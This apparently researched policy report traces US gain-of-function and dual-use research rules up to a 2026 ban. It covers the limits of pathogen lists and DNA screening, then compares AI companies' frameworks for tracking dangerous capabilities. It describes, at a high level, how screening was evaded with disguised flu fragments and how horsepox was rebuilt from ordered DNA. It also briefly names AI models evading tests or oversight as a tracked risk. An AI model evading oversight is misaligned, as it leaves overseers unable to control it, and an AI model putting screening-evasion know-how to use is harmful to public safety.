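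In 2016, the advisory board recommended judging research by the pathogen it would create, whatever organism it started from. The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017, and HHS turned it into a procedure that December. The new category, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, covered highly contagious and highly virulent pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. HHS would review a project before funding it if researchers or officials expected the work to create, transfer or use one.

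This closed the gap that had left out SARS and MERS, since a virus no longer had to be on a list to be covered. However, HHS was the only department to set up a review under the guidance, and it rarely used that review. Epstein counted four projects that had gone through these frameworks by 2025.

Defenders of the system took the small number as a sign that little dangerous work was going on and that the rules were adequate. Epstein found it surprising, because biosafety professionals had reported far more such research in surveys. HHS did not publish its assessments or say how many projects researchers withdrew after it received them for review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether four is low because the research is rare, because researchers avoided it, or because people did not refer projects they should have.

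One disputed project shows how much the rules' coverage depended on their wording. In work funded by a 2014 NIH grant, scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology inserted spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. Spike proteins help a virus attach to cells. The altered viruses could infect human cells, and critics said that the 2014 pause and the 2017 review should both have covered the project. Others replied that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced anything. NIH reportedly decided that neither rule applied.

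### COVID-19 and the 2023 advice

The pandemic brought elected politicians into a debate that had mostly been among scientists and officials. In December 2022, Congress passed a law authorising the White House science office to issue a policy that would bind every federal agency and everyone receiving federal research money.

Meanwhile, the advisory board was revising its own advice, a task it finished in 2023. The earlier framework had concentrated on pathogens with a high fatality rate, and COVID-19 showed why that was too narrow. The disease killed a small share of the people it infected but was so contagious that it still devastated the world (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). The board's draft proposed that less lethal pathogens could also trigger a review. The board had also discussed software that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

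Lipsitch, by then one of the best-known advocates of tighter rules, thought the draft made important advances but left a lot unaddressed. Many other scientists feared that a wider definition would bring ordinary virology under special review.

### Two categories in 2024

The May 2024 policy was narrower than the proposal those scientists had feared, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but it still covered many more studies than before. It merged the DURC rules and the 2017 framework into one system with two categories.

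Category 1 was DURC, expanded from 15 agents and toxins to a wider range that included everything on the select agent list. The research institution and the funding agency both had to oversee this work.

Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. These were pathogens that an experiment had made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to overcome existing immunity, and that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease. They also had to pose a significant threat to public health, health services or national security. Work on any organism, even a harmless virus, could qualify if the result was dangerous. The agency's parent department also had to review these projects. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explained that the drafters chose the new name because "gain of function" was too vague.

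Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024), finding it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. He was mainly disappointed that the public would not see detailed information about risky projects. Epstein was more troubled that the policy dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. A researcher could now propose making a pathogen that nature would probably never produce and argue that the knowledge might be invaluable in a future pandemic. Epstein argued that since nobody can put a value on such knowledge, it could justify any amount of risk.

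### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, and universities had spent a year preparing for it. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

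By then, the origin of COVID-19 had become a partisan issue. In December 2024, the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably came from a research-related accident, while the minority found that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained plausible. The order accused the previous administration of recklessness and said that COVID-19 had revealed the risk of research without adequate safeguards.

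The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) revived the term "gain-of-function", which the 2024 drafters had abandoned. It defined "dangerous gain-of-function research" as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, could have significant consequences for society, and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes. The outcomes resembled those in the DURC policies, but the order had no list of agents and no separate category for pandemic pathogens. It ended funding for such work in China and other countries with weak oversight, and called for suspending the work in the United States until a new policy was ready.

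NIH stopped accepting applications for this research on 7 May. In June, it announced that it would end the foreign projects and suspend the rest. Its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fit the definition, then shortened the list to those its staff judged did fit. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called this judgement inappropriate and said that its deputy director had ordered a pause on every project on the original list.

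Tuberculosis research was affected most. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, 12 of which NIH had flagged under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment. That outcome suits a fast-spreading virus better than tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Experts therefore don't usually expect tuberculosis to cause a sudden pandemic, and scientists have to study resistance to find better drugs. In the letter to the White House, the deputy director flagged another 172 awards, on tuberculosis and other subjects, for possible suspension.

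Reactions were mixed even among people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed parts of it but warned that the order endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter arguing that the agencies had gone far beyond the order's purpose and ignored the close review this work already received.

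### The ban of July 2026

The replacement policy came more than ten months late. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It replaces the 2024 policy and all earlier versions back to 2012, but does not change the select agent and export rules.

In the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dangerous gain-of-function research means work on a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

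- making the agent's harmful effects worse
- weakening immunity to it or a vaccine against it
- making it resist drugs or other protective measures, or helping it evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In theory, they could threaten every living thing. Some scientists think it is too early to ban the work.

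Research that meets the definition cannot receive federal money. Research that could meet it can be funded only after a new independent board has checked that the project will stay outside the ban. The board, whose members come from fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, should normally answer within 90 days. It can review urgent projects faster in a declared health emergency or when national security requires it.

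Researchers and their institutions do most of the work. Lead researchers must state in writing whether each proposal falls under the definition. If it might, they and a committee of at least five experts at their institution must assess its risks and benefits. Researchers must also keep checking their projects. If a project may now fall under the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and any new federal life-science grants for up to five years.

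Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country or institution on a government list of concerns. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to have a group of federal agencies monitor biological research that uses AI instead of refusing to fund it.

The policy, like the earlier ones, mostly doesn't cover private research. Institutions that receive any federal life-science money must report privately funded work that may meet the definition, but those that receive none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. By a 2023 estimate, the private sector does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Regulating private research would probably take a new law.

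The policy did not lift the suspensions NIH had already imposed on projects. NIH's September 2026 page, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, said those projects would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended in November 2026. Another gives them 180 days, until January 2027.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal preparedness office, describes it as a single clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones. Many scientists disagreed that it was clear. Lipsitch told *Science* that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as SEJ reported.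 Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The ASM's Allen Segal said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

### Intended or foreseeable results

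Officials had to decide whether the rules should cover only experiments that aim to make a pathogen more dangerous, or also those that might do so by accident. The 2025 order covered research that seeks or achieves a dangerous result. A proposed experiment has no results yet, so the order covered it only if it sought a dangerous one. Under that wording, officials would have had no reason to stop the mousepox experiment before it produced a vaccine-resistant virus, because the researchers were trying to control mouse plagues.

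A rule based on aims has the advantage that researchers know what they are trying to do, so they can answer truthfully, and an inspector can compare the answer with the research plan. A rule based on foreseeable results asks them to predict something they may have no way of knowing. Gronvall makes this point in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* report, adding that not knowing the result is the reason to do an experiment. A wrong prediction can also lead to a penalty under the 2026 policy, which penalises anyone who fails to recognise and report dangerous results they did not anticipate.

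The opposing argument is that an escaped virus is equally dangerous whatever its makers intended. Careful wording can also help researchers pass a test of aims, since the same experiment can be described as making a virus more infectious or as studying how it infects cells. And reviewers don't have to predict the exact result, only judge whether a dangerous one is likely enough to matter, as NIH did when it applied the 2014 pause.

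A rule meant to prevent accidents is better based on foreseeable results, but it then needs a threshold for how likely a dangerous result can be. The 2026 policy bans research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome but does not define the phrase. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, but not if they would consider it highly unlikely. If experts give an experiment a 10% chance of making a virus more transmissible, that is probably enough to require a review, but the policy does not specify whether it is enough for a ban.

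### Who should judge the research?

Every version of the rules has relied on researchers to identify their own risky work. Nobody else knows the experiments as well, and no central office could closely examine every biology grant application. Researchers also have a personal reason to be careful because, as one told the Washington Post in 2025, they and their students would be the first people infected if a pathogen escaped.

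That is a good reason to trust them about everyday laboratory safety, but a weaker one for pandemics, where most of the victims would be strangers, and it hardly applies to misuse of a published method. Researchers who report a risk may lose a grant, as may their university. A funding agency that has already backed a line of research also has an interest in finding it acceptable. The four reviews under the earlier frameworks are consistent with this worry but don't prove it. Bhattacharya wrote that under the new policy, funding agencies would no longer mark their own work.

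The new board is a real change, but it decides only on projects sent to it. Researchers still make the first judgement, their institutions check it, and the funding agency is supposed to catch what both miss. The board may also audit up to 25% of the projects that researchers declare harmless, but the policy sets no minimum, so it could audit none. Epstein's puzzle about missing projects could therefore recur, although audits would at least give the government a way to investigate it.

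The episode at NIH in 2025 is a warning about the opposite mistake. The institute's staff had the expertise to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones, but their superiors overruled them when they tried to. The superiors reasonably argued that the order called for a pause first and a judgement later. But a year later, 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Some of the others used no pathogens and studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses. Independent judges need as much expertise as the people they replace, and they must be willing to let projects go ahead.

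### Do vague terms deter useful science?

The suspended tuberculosis projects show that a vague definition can stop useful work when officials apply it cautiously. It is harder to tell how many scientists avoid a subject because they are unsure of the rules, since nobody counts the proposals they never write. Segal fears that scientists will give more weight to the risk of losing all federal funding for five years than to the public benefit of their research. That risk gives them good reason to choose another topic when they can't tell whether a project is banned.

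Precise terms have failed too. In September 2014, any university could look up the 15 agents on the DURC list, but the list did nothing to control dangerous work on SARS or MERS. Congressional Research Service analysts add that people can exploit the exact wording of a definition to continue research outside it. Wolinetz (2024) argued in Senate testimony that oversight has to be flexible because policy seldom moves as fast as science. On this view, it is a strength that the United States has revised its rules as new threats appeared.

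The government could keep the definition broad and still make it clear to researchers by publishing worked examples, such as a drug-resistance experiment in tuberculosis that is allowed and one in a pandemic flu strain that isn't. It could also answer researchers' questions quickly, before they apply for grants. The 2026 policy leaves such details to the agencies' guidance. Until researchers have that guidance, many will find it safest to treat every doubtful experiment as forbidden, while others may assume that the policy allows theirs.

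## What did the biosecurity lists miss, and what did they cost?

A longer list would have prevented only some of the known failures. Anthrax had been on the American select agent list for four years when someone mailed it to newsrooms and senators. Smallpox had been on the list for twenty years when scientists showed how a laboratory might rebuild the virus from purchased DNA. In other cases, the danger was not on any list, or experts could not agree on whether the rules covered it.

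| Kind of failure | Case | Would a new entry have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| A danger on no list | Mirror bacteria | Yes, once somebody saw the danger |
| Disputed coverage | Boston University's coronavirus study | Partly |
| A new route to a listed harm | Horsepox synthesis | No, smallpox was already listed |
| Misuse by an insider | The anthrax letters, if the FBI is right | No, anthrax was already listed |

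### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would reverse both. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that such a bacterium might cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people. The 38 authors included scientists who had hoped to build one, and most of the group had at first doubted the danger.

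They argue that a mirror bacterium could feed itself, because common species such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no left or right form. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. The immune system normally clears them, but its defences depend heavily on molecular shape. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the enzymes that cut up foreign proteins to alert the immune system, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect a mirror one. Medicines might save some patients, but nobody could treat every field, forest and wild animal.

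The biochemist David Perrin disputes this. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells because the drugs don't depend on handedness. Antibiotics would help patients but not ecosystems, so that objection is weaker. But if immune systems responded strongly to whole mirror bacteria, much of the scenario would not happen. Researchers can investigate this with mirror molecules alone, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is funding such work.

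Scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, but more than thirty years passed before anyone published a thorough analysis. Meanwhile, governments paid for steps towards creating such organisms. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

Officials had little reason to object under the existing categories. Lists of named organisms couldn't include one that didn't exist. The organism could be based on a harmless gut bacterium, so reviewers looking for more dangerous versions of known pathogens would probably have missed it. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed the work because its purpose was peaceful.

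Opinion changed quickly after the 2024 warning. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Two of the paper's authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

Governments and international bodies have done less. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, while the British funding agency UKRI added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A brief from United Nations University called for international safeguards well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The July 2026 American ban on federal funding is a single footnote in the U.S. Government policy and does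 not bind laboratories that take no federal money. As of September, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, 虎嗅网 reported.

Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a full set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, but would allow research on individual mirror molecules because it may lead to longer-lasting drugs. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists would stop earlier, before anyone builds a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Supporters of the work reply that a mirror ribosome would make useful molecules easier to manufacture and is still far from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, one of Adamala's co-authors, argues against drawing the line just before the final step, because even a small breach would then put the world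 at risk.

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also favours acting early. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists, and think containing it afterwards may be impossible. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make a mirror organism in ten to thirty years. This unusually long warning came from scientists examining their own field's ambitions, not from an official review of a list.

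### The Boston University study

In October 2022, a team at Boston University released a study of why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than the original strain. The researchers gave the original virus Omicron's spike protein. The combined virus killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. The mice were engineered to be highly vulnerable to the virus, so the death rates do not carry over to people. The study suggested that much of Omicron's mildness came from parts of the virus other than the spike.

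Newspapers reported that the university had created a deadlier virus, which was true compared with Omicron. The university compared it with the original strain instead and said that its researchers had made the virus less dangerous. The 2017 framework covered pathogens made more transmissible or more virulent, but when a virus has two parents, whether it meets that definition can depend on which parent reviewers use as the baseline.

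Neither the policy on dual-use research of concern nor the select agent list covered a hybrid of two COVID-19 variants. The policy listed 15 agents, and the COVID-19 virus was not one of them. In 2021, officials added some laboratory-made hybrids of the virus to the select agent list, but only those containing dangerous genes from the earlier SARS virus.

The researchers had acknowledged NIH grants, and NIH said it should have been told about the experiment beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself, and that its biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission had approved the work. Listing the virus might have ensured a federal review, but the reviewers would still have had to choose a baseline.

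### Horsepox from bought DNA

The smallpox virus is so tightly controlled that only two laboratories officially hold it, one in the United States and one in Russia. In July 2017, news broke that the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues had recreated a related virus, horsepox, without a sample of it. They had ordered its DNA in ten pieces from a commercial supplier and assembled them. The project took about six months and cost roughly $100,000.

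Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, and the team hoped to develop a better smallpox vaccine. But a method that works for horsepox would very probably work for smallpox, whose genome is slightly shorter. Critics thought the vaccine unnecessary because safer smallpox vaccines were already available, and they feared that the team had shown others how to make smallpox. Evans argued that the result was predictable and that the world had to accept that scientists could do this.

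Another team had already built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, but the horsepox genome is nearly thirty times as long, so building it showed that smallpox was not too large to make. Guarding the two official smallpox stocks gives much less protection if a capable laboratory can make the virus from pieces of DNA.

The American rules address this only in part. The select agent list covers synthetic DNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. But according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), it covers only whole genomes, so a buyer could order a dangerous fragment without holding anything on the list. WHO limits how much smallpox DNA a laboratory may hold but relies on governments and suppliers to enforce the limit.

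### The anthrax letters

In 2001, the select agent rules still covered only transfers between laboratories. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters were sent that year by Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. If so, controlling transfers could not have prevented the attack, because Ivins handled the bacterium as part of his job.

No court tested that conclusion. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The main scientific evidence was a set of four genetic variants in the spores from the letters. The FBI tested hundreds of laboratory samples for these variants, and the few samples with all four traced back to a flask in Ivins's care. Other people had access to that flask or to spores from it, and the FBI ruled them out by conventional detective work. In 2011, a committee of the National Research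 Council found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not prove on its own where the spores came from. Congress's auditors later criticised the statistics behind the genetic tests.

Whoever posted the letters had obtained a listed organism. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must now carry out suitability checks, which are a sensible response to the FBI's account. But the government also greatly increased spending on biodefence after the attack, which brought more people into anthrax research and so created more potential insiders, although each had to pass stricter checks.

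### Do lists give false assurance?

In 2006, a National Academies committee led by Stanley Lemon and David Relman criticised the reliance on lists of agents. Its report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*, argued that a list can make people feel safer than they are and less alert to new dangers. The committee thought it futile to predict exactly how a terrorist or hostile state would misuse biology. It wanted governments to look at the properties that make a pathogen dangerous and at how new technology might alter them.

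Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues add in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that modern biotechnology increasingly uses parts from one organism to give another a new trait. Knowing the species therefore tells a regulator less than it once did.

There is some evidence that lists encourage complacency. *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024) describes "checkbox compliance" under the policy that listed 15 agents, which arose because researchers working with anything else could ignore the policy. However, some institutions told NIH in 2017 that they were also considering the risks of research on unlisted agents. Wolinetz, who helped administer American biosecurity policy, thinks the policy made researchers more aware of the dangers by forcing them to stop and consider the risks. Nobody has measured whether these laboratories became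 more or less vigilant overall.

Defenders of lists reply that lists are clear and enforceable, as the select agent rules show. Broader definitions have proved much harder to write. According to Wolinetz, experts spent years looking for a definition of worrying research that would cover dangerous studies without including too many harmless ones. Officials settled on 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment because the experts never agreed. When the government tried broader wording in 2024, the biosafety staff Gillum and colleagues brought together worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules in opposite ways.

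Pannu and colleagues, who criticize lists, still consider them useful for controlling access to whole organisms, including through export rules and policing. The Lemon-Relman critique is therefore stronger when officials use a list to decide which experiments to review than when they use one to decide who may keep a culture, since an experiment can produce something that isn't on the list. American policy now roughly follows this division. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the rules for funding research no longer depend on a limited list of pathogens, while the select agent list remains in force.

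### What listing cost researchers

The best-known attempt to measure how much the select agent rules hindered research is a 2010 study by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman. For research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, they counted papers, authors and collaborations between institutions before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002 tightened the rules. They also compared the number of papers with the research money awarded. For comparison, they looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

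After 2002, more people at more institutions published more papers on both agents. Research did not become concentrated in a few large centres, although the researchers had expected it to. But authors came and went faster than before, which did not happen in the *Klebsiella* research. Some international collaboration on anthrax also declined.

The largest change was in papers per dollar. Each $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 but only three afterwards, Casman told The Scientist in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The cost per paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. For the two agents together, the researchers reported a roughly two- to fivefold rise in costs, according to CMU Portugal, a research partnership involving their university.

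The new laws probably caused only part of that increase. Congress increased biodefence funding enormously at about the same time, and some of the money went to secure buildings and product development, which produce few papers. Even without new rules, a field that suddenly receives far more money may produce fewer papers per dollar. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't correct for this, because research on that bacterium had no similar surge in funding. The number of papers is also a poor measure of their value, since one good vaccine study could be worth more than a dozen minor papers.

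The study also could not count research that nobody started. Wolinetz observes that the security requirements are a high barrier to studying agents that threaten global health but are unlikely to be used as weapons. Morse describes a warning from the scientists Casadevall and Relman that the rules might leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on vaccines and treatments. The growth in anthrax and Ebola papers suggests that the rules did not hinder research on those two agents overall, but both received generous funding. Research on a neglected disease could suffer more if its pathogen were listed without extra money to cover the added costs.

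In October 2001, Iowa State University destroyed an anthrax collection built up over more than seventy years because it was worried about security. The FBI did not object. Some scientists later said the collection might have helped investigators trace the spores in the anthrax letters. The university acted before the new laws took effect, so the registration rules did not cause this loss.

The risk of prosecution under the laws gave individual scientists another reason to discard samples. Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept some anthrax samples that should have been destroyed. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that Foral faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could rule out a military career. There is no reliable count of how many scientists discarded samples for this reason, or of what they threw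 away.

### From single pathogens to families

WHO instead uses a list to direct research towards vaccines, tests and treatments. In 2018, it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen that nobody yet knows to be dangerous. The placeholder gives funders a reason to support methods that would work against many diseases, but a laboratory can't use it to choose which virus to study.

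In 2024, WHO shifted focus from individual pathogens to whole families. More than 200 scientists assessed 28 families of viruses and a core group of bacteria, which together contain over 1,600 pathogens. They also proposed prototypes, representative members of a family that researchers can study in depth to learn about its relatives.

COVID-19 is a good argument for this approach. Its virus was unknown when WHO drew up the 2018 list, but the list included two other coronaviruses, the ones that cause SARS and MERS. Scientists working on MERS had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Several teams saved time by using that technique in their COVID-19 vaccines.

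However, families would be a poor basis for restrictions. The coronavirus family includes several viruses that cause the common cold, and requiring security checks for everyone who studies them would burden many laboratories for little benefit. WHO can use a broad list because the list mainly guides research funding.

### Checking DNA orders

Screening DNA orders adds a check at the point where the horsepox team bought its materials. Suppliers compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. The United States published guidance for them in 2010, and in 2024 it announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. Gillum and colleagues note that President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research required officials to revise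 or replace these rules.

Comparing sequences has two weaknesses. A dangerous virus shares many genes with harmless relatives, so a strict filter stops innocent orders. A buyer can also split an order among suppliers or disguise the pieces. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, a select agent, from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The FBI had approved the test, and the researchers did not break the select agent rules because they never held a complete genome.

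Some developers are therefore trying to screen DNA by what it would do instead of which organism it resembles. A team led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that existing screening software missed many AI-designed variants of harmful proteins, which were meant to do the same job with a different sequence. The team had generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins on a computer. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The team did not make the harmful proteins, so it also relied on software to estimate which variants would work.

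Screening by function could catch a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, but someone still has to decide which functions are dangerous. It also requires accurately predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does, which biologists often can't do. Suppliers of mirror DNA may not need such predictions. BBC Science Focus describes a proposal to allow orders for a few mirror genes but forbid anything close to a whole genome. A supplier could enforce this by checking how much of a genome each order contained.

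### Attacks that never happened

The costs of the lists are visible in budgets, prosecutions and empty freezers, but a deterred attack usually leaves no record. Larry Wayne Harris, who bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995, could not legally do so today. Nobody knows whether Harris would have used the bacteria, or how many others have dropped similar plans after learning they would need a registered laboratory and an FBI check.

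One failed attack suggests that access to the right strain matters. In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria over a district of Tokyo, and no one is known to have fallen ill. Later genetic tests matched the bacteria to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. A more dangerous strain might have killed people. This supports restricting access to such strains, but the American list did not yet exist, so it did not affect the outcome.

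Serious attacks are also so rare that their absence is very weak evidence that pathogen controls worked. Righetti estimated that one kind of engineered epidemic had about a 0.15% chance of happening each year without further help from AI. Suppose that chance would be twice as high without any pathogen controls. The probability of going 25 years without such an epidemic would then be about 96% with the controls and 93% without them.

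## How do AI companies choose which capabilities to track?

AI companies mostly set their own criteria for which capabilities to track, whereas Congress told American officials what to consider when they listed dangerous pathogens. Some companies explain their criteria better than others. OpenAI and Meta publish the criteria a danger must meet before they track it. Google describes how it derives its thresholds, and Anthropic leaves its selection criteria to separate risk reports.

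OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out in April 2025, and the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise it. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a policy from February 2025.

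| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | A critical level and a lower one | Three outcomes |
| Cyber attacks | Tracked | No threshold | A critical level | Three outcomes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | A threshold | Two critical levels | Part of loss of control |
| Evading tests or oversight | Second tier | Part of a threshold for misaligned AI | A lower level | Part of loss of control |
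| Nuclear weapons | Second tier | No threshold | Same levels as biology and chemistry | No outcome |
| Manipulating people | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | An exploratory critical level | Only as fraud |

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI commits to testing a capability with each major release only if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- plausible: OpenAI can trace how the capability would lead to severe harm
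- measurable: OpenAI has or can build tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- net new: without advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill, using tools such as those available in 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right

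OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence. Meta (2025) had published four criteria two months earlier, and OpenAI kept them almost word for word. OpenAI mainly added "measurable" and put numbers on "severe", where Meta had referred only to large-scale, devastating effects. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, gives similar reasons for singling out certain risks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The companies' lists are therefore not independent, just as the early pathogen lists were not, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

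Three capabilities met OpenAI's criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyber attacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving people with basic technical training meaningful help to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as those in the CDC's top category. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, so it committed to halting development until it had.

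OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and adds expert red-teaming or laboratory studies when the results are unclear. It also uses its biology tests as a guide to chemistry, because it considers biological attacks potentially worse. This saves effort but could miss a jump in chemistry alone, like the one researchers produced by altering a drug-discovery model.

### Hard cases for the criteria

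The plausibility criterion works badly for loss of control, because the path to disaster would depend on the choices of machines that nobody has built yet. Meta concedes that many of the possible harms may be unforeseeable, so it lists two earlier outcomes instead: losing its ability to judge a model's safety before release, and losing its ability to monitor a model in use. Both are much easier to trace than a final catastrophe. Whether a danger counts as plausible can therefore depend on how someone describes it. It also depends on whether anyone has studied it in detail. Mirror bacteria would have failed this test for thirty years, since nobody had published a thorough account of the harm they might do.

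Nuclear weapons are a hard case for the "measurable" criterion. OpenAI explains that a company can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The company would therefore struggle to test whether a model's advice would help someone build a bomb, but this doesn't make the danger any smaller. Excluding the capability can also become self-perpetuating, because a company has less reason to pay for a test of something it doesn't track. The best defence of the criterion is that a promise to test for something untestable would be empty. That is a reason to develop a test, but it doesn't show that the capability can wait. OpenAI also applies the criterion loosely, since it tracks self-improvement even though it describes the danger from it as "hard-to-track" acceleration.

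Whether ordinary cybercrime counts as severe harm depends on the definition. Anterola and colleagues estimated that open access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, which is less than the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition. But that definition has no time limit, and it is unclear whether thousands of small thefts should count together. OpenAI also uses a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. There, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses from a single incident.

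The "net new" criterion excludes less than its name suggests, because a harm can count as new if it is cheaper, larger or within reach of less skilled people. A model that made ransomware attacks much cheaper could therefore qualify, even though criminals already use ransomware. Meta's first version of the criterion had a more serious flaw, because it compared AI with all existing tools and resources. Read literally, this would have removed a danger from the list as soon as any AI model could help with it, since that model would then be an existing tool. OpenAI fixed this by excluding advanced AI from the comparison, and Meta's second version does the same.

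Other companies' models still affect how OpenAI responds. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

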